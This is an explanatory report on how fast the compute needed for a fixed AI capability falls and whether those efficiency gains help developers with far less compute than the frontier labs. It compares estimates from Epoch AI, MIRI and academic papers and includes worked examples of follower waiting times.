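# Whether Algorithmic Efficiency Gains Reach AI Developers That Lack Frontier Compute

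## What are algorithmic efficiency gains, and who lacks frontier compute?

Algorithmic efficiency gains are reductions in the computation needed to train an AI model to a given level of capability that come from better methods or data rather than better chips. Researchers disagree about who benefits. Some argue that the gains favour the largest laboratories, because finding better methods requires large experiments and some methods give their full benefit only in very large training runs. Others argue that methods spread through publications, staff moves and copied model outputs, so developers with modest budgets can reach any fixed level of capability fairly soon after the leaders and at much lower cost.

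The answer matters to governments because several proposals for controlling advanced AI depend on how much computation a developer uses. Regulators would require reports on training runs above a threshold, or export authorities would keep chips from a rival. *The Closing Window* (2026), an analysis of how such controls could fail, points out that the computation needed to train a dangerous model falls each year. In its limiting case, someone could train such a model on a single consumer graphics card. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), however, notes that researchers need chips to develop and test better methods, so restricting chips may slow the efficiency gains themselves.

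### Training compute and the size of a gain

Developers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic step on a chip. Training compute is the total FLOP used to train a model. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros. Training has two stages. In pre-training, a model learns from very large bodies of text. In post-training, which typically uses far less data, developers turn the model into an assistant or teach it to reason through problems.

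Training compute is a good yardstick because of scaling laws, which researchers have found by experiment in language, images and several other domains. As a developer increases training compute, model size and data together, performance improves along a smooth curve. The curve flattens, so each further step of improvement requires multiplying the compute rather than adding a fixed amount.

Because of this regularity, researchers can express an improvement in method as a quantity of compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) defines a technique's compute-equivalent gain by comparing two models. Both are trained with compute C, as efficiently as existing methods allow, but the second also uses the new technique and performs better. The gain is C′ divided by C, where C′ is the estimated compute that would have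 produced the higher performance without the technique. If a technique raises a score as much as training with five times the compute would have, the gain is 5.

One case that Davidson and colleagues studied is Toolformer, a small language model trained to call a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, a much larger model trained with about 20 times more compute, on benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about time. The gain on those benchmarks therefore exceeds 20, while the additional training used about 0.1% as much compute as the original run. Such figures hold only for the task measured. For InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on human preferences, Davidson and colleagues put the gain above 3,900 at following instructions and found no gain on many other language benchmarks.

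Cheaper chips also lower the price of a capability, so their effect is easy to confuse with that of algorithmic efficiency gains. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, due to both better chips and better methods. Their model separates the two effects as performance = A(H(i)), where i is an investment in dollars, H converts the dollars into operations at current chip prices, and A converts the operations into performance with current methods. Algorithmic efficiency gains are improvements in A alone. The name is a little misleading, because much of the improvement comes from better training data rather than better algorithms, according to an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI development.

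### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of a better method that every developer adopts. The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less compute, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given amount of compute yields higher performance, so every developer can achieve more, including the largest. On a graph with compute on the horizontal axis and performance on the vertical axis, the new method shifts the whole curve, and the access and performance effects are the horizontal and vertical sizes of that shift.

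Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) had already derived this pair of effects for training data in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, and the reasoning also applies to compute. Let f(d) be the performance achieved with a quantity d, and assume that f always rises with d. A more efficient method makes d as useful as some larger quantity g(d) used to be, so performance becomes f(g(d)). Performance at any fixed quantity therefore rises, which is the performance effect. The old performance can also be reached with less than d, which is the access effect. As long as more compute always helps, the two effects always occur together. In the simplest version, g(d) = a × d, with the same factor a for small and large developers. It is disputed whether this holds for real methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the gains it measured to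 two changes whose benefit grows with compute.

Pilz and colleagues illustrate the consequences with three kinds of actor: a large compute investor that spends heavily to advance the frontier, a secondary actor with a moderate budget, and an individual or academic group with a very small one. A model gains some useful ability, "Capability X", once it passes a certain level of performance. At first, nobody can afford to train such a model. As methods improve, the large investor trains one first, followed by the secondary actor and later the individual or academic group. By then, the large investor has moved well beyond Capability X.

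In a hypothetical example, the leader has 100 units of compute for a training run, a follower has 10 and a university group has 0.1. Capability X requires 1,000 units with the methods of year 0. Better methods then cut that requirement by a factor of 10 each year for everyone, while budgets stay the same. The table shows each developer's budget divided by the compute that Capability X requires that year. A developer reaches X when this ratio gets to 1.

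| Year | Compute required for Capability X | Leader | Follower | University group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 1 | 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 | 1 |

The follower matches the leader's year-1 model in year 2, and the university group matches it in year 4. But in every row the leader's multiple is ten times the follower's, so the follower reaches the leader's old level of capability without gaining on the leader.

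In this model, the delay is the logarithm of the compute gap divided by the logarithm of the yearly gain. A tenfold gap means a delay of one year if methods improve tenfold a year, and about 2.1 years if they improve threefold. For a thousandfold gap, the delays are three years and about 6.3 years. The delay does not depend on the leader's later spending. If the leader tripled its compute every year from year 1 onwards, its lead would grow, but the follower would still reach Capability X in year 2. People who say that small developers are catching up and people who say that they are falling behind can therefore both be right, because the first group is measuring the time to reach a fixed capability and the second is measuring the gap with the leader.

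The example follows Pilz and colleagues in assuming, for simplicity, that budgets stay constant, everyone gets every improvement at once, and developers have only the models they train themselves. None of these assumptions holds in practice. Leaders' budgets have grown faster than others', which widens their lead. Leaders have also become more secretive, and followers cannot use methods they do not know. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, can narrow the gap by letting small groups have a capability without training anything.

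Some tasks have a performance ceiling. Software has recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a larger budget now improves accuracy very little. On such tasks the performance effect fades while the access effect continues, and small developers eventually close the whole gap. Pilz and colleagues add that a leader may still keep its market because customers find it costly to switch. How far this reasoning applies to general-purpose models depends on whether the uses people care about have such a ceiling, and nobody has shown one for most of those uses.

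### Catch-up progress and progress at the frontier

One way to measure the access effect is to take a capability that some model already has and track the least compute anyone has since used to match it. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls this catch-up progress. Release dates, benchmark scores and estimates of training compute are enough to calculate it, at least roughly.

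Progress at the frontier is harder to measure. It is the rate at which the best models improve because of better methods, for a given growth in compute. To isolate the contribution of methods, researchers would need to know how well old methods would perform at today's scale, but hardly anyone spends a frontier budget on outdated methods. Researchers therefore train a series of smaller models with the old methods and extrapolate along the scaling law. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) instead searches released models for cases where capability rose on an unchanged training budget, and for cases where the compute needed for the same capability fell.

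In the model of Pilz and colleagues, catch-up progress and frontier progress would run at the same speed, since all developers move along the same curve. The MIRI post gives reasons why catch-up progress might be faster. Once a strong model exists, other developers can use it to generate high-quality training data for smaller models. The first success also proves that the goal is attainable, which draws effort towards it, and details of the method may get out. These advantages mostly help followers, since the leader had to succeed without them. However, if extra compute yields diminishing returns at the frontier, better methods are worth correspondingly more there, though the post leaves open how strong this effect is on practical tasks.

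A fast catch-up rate is evidence that capabilities will spread soon after someone first reaches them, but only weak evidence about whether the leaders are progressing quickly or will be overtaken. Confusing the catch-up rate with the leaders' rate of progress accounts for some of the confusion over the published figures, which range from a threefold to a sixtyfold fall in compute per year. The threefold figure covers only pre-training, while the sixtyfold figure is a catch-up rate that includes post-training.

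### Three routes for a developer with less compute

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a newsletter essay on whether Chinese and open-model companies can compete, lists three ways a developer with limited compute can become more efficient. It can discover better methods and improve its data itself, copy others' discoveries, or use stronger models, chiefly by training on their outputs.

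Of these routes, only independent discovery could let a developer overtake the frontier. A shortage of compute may even encourage it. A laboratory with few chips has reason to try risky ideas that could save a lot of compute, while a leader loses far more if such an idea fails in a very large training run. But discovery also requires experiment compute, which is used for research runs rather than the final training run of a released model, and the leaders have more of it.

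Epoch AI estimates that final training runs account for only a small fraction of research and development compute at the laboratories for which it has data. Most of the rest goes to finding out what works, and a developer that copies a known method could in principle skip much of that search. In practice, it still has to work out how to make the method work, and MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers, continue to use much more compute for experiments than for final runs.

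Distillation, as developers loosely use the term, means training on a stronger model's outputs. In the original, stricter sense, a smaller model learns from all the probabilities a larger model assigns to possible outputs, which outsiders usually cannot see. Distillation depends on access to the stronger model, and the model's owner can restrict that access. It can help a developer catch up but is not enough by itself to put that developer ahead.

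To judge whether a route for spreading efficiency gains matters to the race at the frontier, Epoch AI asks whether it helps compute-poor developers more than compute-rich ones. If both benefit equally from the same technique, a tenfold gap in compute remains tenfold. Leaders also read the academic literature and examine open models, so these routes can help them too. The test matters much less for predicting when a particular capability will become widely available, because a gain that everyone shares equally still brings that capability within followers' budgets.

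### Who is compute-poor

A small group of developers leads in computing capacity, which Epoch AI measures in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for December 2025 of about 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's superintelligence laboratory and 615,000 for SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok. The uncertainty is wide (1.25 to 2.19 million for OpenAI), and the figures include chips used to serve customers. By the median estimates, SpaceXAI has the least capacity of the five but still over a third of OpenAI's. A developer with a tenth of OpenAI's capacity would have about 174,000 H100-equivalents, and one with a thousandth would have about 1,700.

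MiniMax and Zhipu AI, which also trades as Z.ai, belong to the tier with around a tenth of frontier compute or somewhat less. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the two combined. Its separately published data show about $6.8 billion for Anthropic over the year, $180 million for MiniMax over nine months and $192 million for Zhipu over six. Scaled up to a full year, Zhipu's spending comes to about an eighteenth of Anthropic's and MiniMax's to about a twenty-eighth. For research and training compute alone, without the cost of serving users, the fractions are about an eleventh and a twenty-second. These ratios are rough because the Anthropic figures rest on press reports of the company's projections, and scaling up part of a year probably understates the spending of two companies that were growing.

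The gap has probably widened since. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and its compute spending is growing about fourfold a year. MiniMax (2026) reported research and development expenses of $296.9 million for the first half of 2026, 2.4 times the figure a year earlier. Zhipu's rose by 36.6% to 2.1 billion yuan (a little over $300 million), according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026). The Chinese figures include staff and exclude the cost of serving users, so they can't be compared directly with Anthropic's. The growth rates are a better comparison, although part of Anthropic's increase pays for serving customers rather than training models.

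Companies at this level have limited resources only in comparison with frontier developers. They spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year, train their own models from scratch and can run sizeable experiments. Many are Chinese and many release open-weight models, but the two groups only partly overlap. Which companies are at this level changes with their access to chips and their strategy.

Most universities and small firms probably have no more than a thousandth of the leaders' compute. Epoch AI's explorer covers only the five leaders, and comparable figures for academic groups are scarce, but a thousandth would be 1,700 H100s, a large cluster for a university. These developers cannot pre-train anything near the frontier, but they can improve open-weight models. Davidson and colleagues found that the post-training techniques they surveyed typically cost less than 1% as much as the original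 training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01%. They cite $50 million as the cost of GPT-4's training compute, so those limits would be $500,000 and $5,000.

The two tiers may therefore benefit differently. A method that cut compute requirements tenfold, and that the leaders somehow lacked, would let a developer with a tenth of their compute match them, but a university group with a thousandth would still be short by a factor of 100.

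## How fast does the compute for a fixed capability fall?

The faster the compute needed for a fixed capability falls, the sooner a developer with little compute can match the leaders' present capability. Researchers estimate how fast it falls in two ways. Some track catch-up progress by fitting a line through the models that reached a fixed capability with the least compute. Others write an equation that relates performance to compute and time, fit it to a large set of models, and calculate the rate from the result. Both approaches rely on whatever models companies have released. Experiments that compare old and new methods directly exist only at much smaller scales.

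### Fitting a line through the cheapest models

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Aaron Scher took training compute estimates from Epoch AI's database and measured capability with the Intelligence Index, which the model-testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from ten benchmarks. He set a threshold at every fifth point of the index. For each threshold, he selected the first model in the data to pass it and each later model that used less training compute than any earlier model that had passed it. He then fitted a line to the logarithm of these models' compute against release date, and its slope gives the yearly fall in compute.

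The models came out between March 2023 and September 2025. Six of them define the line for 15 points, which falls 11× a year, and six define the line for 40 points, which falls about 16× a year. The median across the thresholds is also about 16× a year. Scher's average, weighted by his trust in each threshold, is 57×, which he rounds to 60×. Taking other studies into account, he expected a smaller fall of about 20× over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

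Scher checked the trend against two Alibaba models. He calculated that Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Seven and a half months later, Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B, which was more capable and took about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, an elevenfold reduction. At that pace, training compute would fall about 46-fold in a year.

### Fitting a statistical model

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which analysed 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. The paper measured performance by loss, which is lower when a model predicts the next word of a text more accurately. It started from a known scaling law, used in the simplified form L = A/N^α + B/D^β, where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants.

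To account for better methods, Ho and colleagues assumed that each parameter and each word of training text becomes more useful by a constant factor every year, as if the model were larger and trained on more text. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text, so the two yearly factors multiply into a single gain in compute. In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months, a fall of 2.7× a year that later authors round to 3×.

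The first version of Ho and colleagues' paper gave a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months for the halving time of compute, equivalent to a yearly fall of 1.8× to 6.3×. The version published at NeurIPS has a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months, or 1.5× to 64× per year. The central estimate barely changed, but the upper end of the yearly fall rose tenfold. The data also stop in 2023, before companies began training models to reason.

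*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* updated the approach by combining 38 benchmarks into one capability score for 179 models. It fitted C = k × log(F) + b, where C is the capability score, F is training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of a developer's methods and data. It estimated an average k of 0.168 from three families of Llama models, because Meta had trained the models in each family with the same recipe at different sizes. For the most capable models at each date, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

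The result depends heavily on k. A smaller k means that compute contributes less to capability, so better methods must account for more of the observed progress. The Llama 2 family has a k of 0.20, which implies that the compute for a fixed capability falls 4× a year, while the Llama 3.1 family has a k of 0.12, which implies 20×. Including the uncertainty within each family, the range is 1× to 50×.

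Other reasonable choices also changed the estimate. When the team estimated k from every model with a known compute figure, the rate was 2.7×. When they regressed capability on compute and release date together, it was 20×. Fitting lines through the lowest-compute models, as in Scher's approach, gave a median of 10× and a range of 2× to 400×. The results vary so much because newer models usually have both more compute and better methods, which makes the two effects hard to separate in the data.

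| Estimate | Basis | Fall in compute per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 231 models, 2012–2023, pre-training only | about 3× | 1.5–64× (published version) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Up to 179 models, mainly 2023–2025 | about 6× | 1–50× |
| Scher, measured | Cheapest models at each threshold, 2023–2025 | 16× (median) to 60× (weighted average) | mostly 10–100× across variants |
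| Scher, forecast | Judgement, for the year from late 2025 | about 20× | 2–200× |
| Anson Ho at Epoch AI | Judgement, 2026, all training compute | about 10× | 2–50× |

Anson Ho, lead author on both statistical studies, gave the last estimate in a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI. The estimate includes post-training, which published estimates mostly leave out because companies rarely disclose how much compute they spend on it. Ho calls it a best guess that could change from one day to the next. Epoch AI's running list of its work on the subject, *AI software progress*, had no newer estimate in its entries up to September 2026.

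Some estimates are lower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2× to 6× a year, and in 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about 4×. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a sceptical essay whose author claims no expertise in training language models, suggests that Amodei's figure counts some compute twice. A company that buys more chips needs new engineering to use them as fully as it used the old ones. If it records that engineering as an efficiency gain and the extra chips as compute growth, it overstates the total.

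### Uncertain compute figures and short trend lines

Companies with closed models seldom publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. Scher left out the least certain estimates, so his data omit some important models, including OpenAI's o1, which may have been the first model at its level of capability. The line for 45 points therefore starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used a very large amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the same threshold about a week later with much less. Training methods had not improved that much in a week, but this drop makes the line fall about 30,000× a year.

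Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind and a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, argued in a comment that Scher's results depended on Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. He said the developers of both models had used a lot of compute to make up for poor efficiency. When Scher repeated the analysis without them, the weighted average fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. Shah accepted that his claim had been wrong but still thought the drop was large for removing two models.

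The median is safer than Scher's weighted average, which falls from 57× to about 25× without the 45-point line. Each line is based on two to eight models, and short intervals between releases can produce absurd results. For example, GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month after Grok 4's release with around a fifth of the training compute, which would imply a more than 200-million-fold fall per year.

Errors in the compute estimates also matter because they don't cancel out. Scher looks for the model that used the least compute at each capability level, so an estimate that is too low can set the whole trend, while one that is too high usually has no effect. An early version of his analysis gave about 200× a year because of a couple of wrong entries. After correcting them and keeping only the estimates that Epoch AI labels confident, he got a median of 13× and a weighted average of 47×. Missing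 closed models may have the opposite effect, since one of them could have reached a capability with less compute than any model in the data.

Shah also took the wide range of Scher's results, from 1.15× a year at one threshold to over 19,000× at another, as a sign that the method is unreliable. Scher agreed that nobody should trust any particular number from it, but argued that most of the results were well above the 3× he had previously believed. He also argued that the Rosetta Stone paper's preferred method has the same weakness, since it takes k from only 12 Llama models.

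Scher and Shah ended up with similar forecasts of the least compute any developer would need by 29 September 2026 to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese open-weight model that took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher predicted about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a 20-fold fall, and Shah about 3 × 10^23, a roughly 13-fold fall.

Shah suggested reporting two rates, one for catching up with inefficient leaders and one for catching up with efficient ones, the makers of GPT, Claude and Gemini. An inefficient leader leaves easy savings for the next developer. The rate for efficient leaders is usually the relevant one for a developer that has little compute and wants a frontier capability, and it is probably lower than Scher's headline rate.

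### Benchmark tuning and the cost of running a model

Developers can tune a model to do well on particular benchmarks without making it much better at anything else. If newer models are more heavily tuned than older ones, the compute needed for a given capability appears to fall faster than it does. Scher acknowledges this limitation. His index also gives a lot of weight to recent kinds of task, such as using software tools, which almost nobody was training models to do in 2023. He defends this choice on the grounds that it reflects what people now use models for, but his thresholds therefore don't quite measure a fixed capability.

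The Rosetta Stone paper tested whether companies tune their models for benchmarks by comparing scores on benchmarks that leading companies had reported with scores on benchmarks that none of them had reported. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported ones, equivalent to two to three months of frontier progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. If it were real and had built up evenly over two and a half years, it would lower the estimate of 6× a year to about 4.4×. The test is fairly weak because a company may tune for a benchmark without reporting it. Private benchmarks, whose questions developers never see, would be a stricter check.

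Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, so they can perform better without more training compute but use more compute on each run. Scher scored these models at their highest reasoning effort but counted only their training compute. Shah objected that training compute is no longer a good proxy for the resources a capability requires.

The newer of the two Alibaba models was about eleven times cheaper to train but more expensive to use. Scher estimated that running the whole index cost about $38 with the newer model and $3.40 with the older one, mainly because the newer model wrote about seven times as much text.

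Scher replied that the cost of using a model is small in absolute terms. He cited a study in which language models produced working software exploits for about $24 each, a sum that would hardly stop a malicious group. Shah agreed that the cost might not matter for a catastrophic use, but thought it did for the economically useful tasks current models perform. Each point seems right for a different kind of developer. A group that needs a capability a few times mainly has to afford the training, while a company serving millions of customers also has to pay for every answer.

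*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lists an estimate of how fast the price of running open-weight models falls at a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, the price falls 3.2× a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5× to 6.8×. This rate is for running models, so it can't replace an estimate for training. Scher treats such figures as mild evidence that his own range is too high.

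### Differences between laboratories

*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) criticises the 2024 study's assumption that efficiency depends only on the date. In practice, some laboratories have better methods than others in the same year, and laboratories decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work in smaller experiments.

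Whitfill concentrates on data and simplifies the equation to ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year × Y − β × ε. Y is the year, and ε is how much better a laboratory's methods are than the average for that year. The rate of progress is β_year/β. Since researchers cannot observe ε, their estimate of β absorbs part of its effect, and the direction of the error depends on who has the good methods:

- If laboratories with the largest datasets also have the best methods, the fit gives data too much credit. β comes out too high and the rate of progress too low.
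- If laboratories with better methods manage with less data, β comes out too low and the rate too high.

Experiments that hold the methods fixed give a β of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. At first pass, this suggests that Ho and colleagues overstated the rate of progress by a factor of about nine. The factor applies to the growth rate, so a fall of 2.7× a year would become a fall of about 12% a year. Whitfill warns that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had attributed the gap to the scale of the models in their dataset.

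Whitfill also ran a simulation with the dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study and a true growth rate of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 93% when the quality of methods had a correlation of −0.5 with dataset size, and 16.5% when the correlation was +0.5. The size of these errors depends on how much laboratories differ, which he had to assume. The problem affects almost any estimate based on released models, and he recommends experiments in which researchers assign compute or methods at random.

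Ho conceded in his Epoch AI essay that the argument is potentially devastating for the 2024 estimate. He still thinks that progress of several times a year is likely, partly because different approaches suggest it. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the studies share much of their data and lack the same information about laboratories.

Direct comparisons between an old model and a new one are better evidence against a rate as low as 12%. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 and does much better on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Ho derives a gain of 2× to 5× a year from this case. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, a recent model that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73. The paper attributes about a sixfold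 saving to cheaper hardware, which leaves about a hundredfold over seven years, or 1.9× a year. Two cases can't establish a general rate, but a gain of 12% a year would have saved only about 2.2× over those seven years.

The essay's main criticism is that much of the threefold rate comes from the two changes in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that favour large training runs. If so, a small developer would benefit less.

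### How long a follower waits

The table uses the delay formula from the earlier example to convert these rates into waiting times in years. A follower with 1/k of the leader's compute waits ln(k)/ln(g) years if the compute requirement falls by a factor of g each year.

| Yearly fall (g) | 1/10 of the leader's compute | 1/100 | 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3.3 | 6.6 | 10.0 |
| 3× | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
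| 6× | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 10× | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 20× | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 60× | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

The wait depends on the logarithm of g, so uncertainty about the rate matters less than the width of Ho's interval might suggest. The interval runs from 2× to 50×, a 25-fold range, but a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would wait between 3.3 and 0.6 years, less than a sixfold range. Going from 3× to 10× shortens the wait much more than going from 20× to 60×. Very low rates make the wait much longer. At the 12% a year implied by Whitfill's first pass, the same developer would wait about 20 years.

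Followers also get more compute over time. If a follower's training compute grows by a factor h each year, the wait becomes ln(k)/ln(g × h). If g is 3 and the follower doubles its compute every year, it matches a leader with ten times its compute after 1.3 years instead of 2.1.

Choosing g also means making assumptions about the follower. Scher's rates come from the model that used the least training compute in the world at each capability level, so they describe the most efficient follower rather than a typical one. They also include models trained on the outputs of stronger models, without counting the compute used to train the stronger models. Scher thinks this is right for measuring catch-up, because followers will use existing models whenever they can. A lower rate applies to a developer that cannot use them.

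The formula's most important assumption is that every developer gets the same gain at the same time. If better methods take a year to reach other developers, every figure in the table rises by a year. If a developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute gains only 2× a year from methods that give the leader 3×, its wait rises from 4.2 years to 6.6.

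## Are the gains smaller for smaller training runs?

The waiting times above assume that gains are scale-invariant, meaning that a better method reduces the compute needed by the same factor in training runs of any size. Some methods instead have scale-dependent gains, which are larger in larger runs. If most progress were scale-dependent, small runs would benefit less from each new method, and some of the yearly rates in the previous section would also reflect growing budgets rather than better methods.

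### How a gain can grow with compute

Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have some loss. Scaling laws describe the rest, the reducible loss. With an old method, the reducible loss at training compute C is A·C^(−α), where A is a constant and α determines how quickly the loss falls as compute rises. With a new method, it is B·C^(−β).

Suppose a run with the old method uses compute C. The new method reaches the same loss with a different amount C′, where B·C′^(−β) = A·C^(−α). Solving for C′ gives (B/A)^(1/β) · C^(α/β). Dividing C by this amount gives the compute-equivalent gain:

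gain = (A/B)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β)

If the exponents are equal, the last term is 1 and the gain is the same at every scale. If β is larger than α, the gain grows with C.

For example, if A = B = 1, α = 0.1 and β = 0.2, the gain is the square root of C. A run of 100 units of compute with the old method has a reducible loss of 0.63. The new method reaches the same loss with 10 units, a gain of 10. A run of 10,000 units with the old method has a reducible loss of 0.40, which the new method reaches with 100 units, a gain of 100. Below one unit the new method is worse, so a researcher who tested it only in runs that small would reject it.

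Now suppose that a follower has 10 units of compute, a leader has 100, and both adopt the new method. The follower performs as well as it would have with 100 units under the old method, and the leader as well as it would have with 10,000. Measured in old-method compute, the leader's advantage has grown from 10× to 100×. But the follower still needs only ten times its current compute to match the leader, because both now use the same method. With its 10 units, it can also reach a result that used to require 100.

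Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) write in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* that machine learning researchers have generally assumed that changes to a model's design affect the constant in a scaling law but not the exponent. One example they give of an improvement to the constant is Muon, a newer optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training), which improves compute efficiency by about 40% across scales.

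Estimates of yearly progress usually make the same assumption, that the gain doesn't depend on the size of the training run. The main estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* lets b, the quality of a developer's methods and data, rise over time but keeps k, the effect of compute on capability, fixed. The paper acknowledges that progress might raise k instead, in which case the gain would depend on the size of the run. Checking this would require comparing models trained at very different scales, which the paper leaves for later work.

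### Replacing one component at a time

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and six colleagues, is the most direct attempt to measure how much past progress depended on scale. Ho and colleagues had estimated that language model pre-training methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team tried to reproduce that improvement in small experiments.

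In a set of ablation experiments, researchers started with a modern language model of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss. The model needed 1.67 times less compute with the AdamW optimizer than with an older one. Rotary encoding, a newer way of encoding word positions, improved efficiency by 44%, and a newer activation function improved it by 17%. Changing the schedule for the size of each training step made less than 5% difference. None of the changes they tested this way improved efficiency by as much as 4×.

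Multiplying these gains together overstates their joint effect. Reversing four post-2017 changes at once made a measured difference of 1.33×, while the single gains predicted 3.55×. The modern model is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It was only 7.9× more efficient than a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the leading design for language models before 2017, although the single gains multiplied to 21.7×.

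Gundlach's team suggests that the components of a modern model work well together. They compare an ablation to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might perform worse than it did in the Model T. Replacing one part can therefore lower performance by more than that part originally raised it.

The ablations account for less than 10× of the historical 22,000× gain. The team estimated from other research that improvements it did not test add less than another 10×. In small runs, the team could therefore explain less than 100× of the gain.

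### Two changes that help large runs more

To see whether the missing gains appear at larger scales, Gundlach's team trained LSTMs with about 1.6 million to 20 million parameters and transformers with about 1.6 million to 29 million. They estimated an exponent of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern transformer. By the formula above, the gain grows as C^0.28, so it nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute.

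The transformer needed 7.9× less compute than the LSTM to get to a loss of 5.3, which small models can reach, and about 29× less to get to 4.4, which takes a better model. Extending the two curves to the largest training runs of 2017, the year of the first transformer, gives about 77×. These figures come from the latest version of the paper. Discussions from earlier in 2026 quote 6.3× and 26× from the first version.

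Later changes to the transformer had no comparable effect. A transformer with four components reverted to their 2017 versions had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's 0.093. The choice of optimizer also made little difference to the exponent.

The gain from changing how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text also depends on scale. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most additional compute on a larger model, with the number of parameters growing as C^0.73 and the amount of text as C^0.27, where C is training compute. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and text should grow roughly equally. Developers call this Chinchilla scaling, after the model the DeepMind team trained.

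Gundlach's team calculated how much compute a developer would save by switching from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla scaling, assuming that Chinchilla's scaling law is correct. The two rules perform almost equally at around 10^19 FLOP. Above that, a model that follows Kaplan's rule is trained on too little text for its size. Their formula gives a gain of about 1.8× at 10^21 FLOP, 7× at 10^23 and 46× at 10^25. The gain rises more steeply as runs get larger, so it does not come from a simple difference in exponents.

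When Gundlach's team combined all their estimates and extended them to 2023 compute levels, they got a total gain of about 3,360×. The moves from LSTMs to transformers and to Chinchilla scaling explain 88% of it, measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. The remaining 12% amounts to a factor of only about 2.6. The total is about 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000× that Ho and colleagues estimated. Better data and many small improvements could account for the difference.

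### Progress relative to what?

A scale-dependent method can look like steady progress even when nobody has invented anything new. Gundlach's team uses a growth rate of 4.2× a year for the compute in frontier training runs. At that rate, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by about 1.5× each year, only because the runs get larger. A researcher would therefore record a 50% annual improvement in methods when measuring from an LSTM baseline, but none when measuring from today's transformer.

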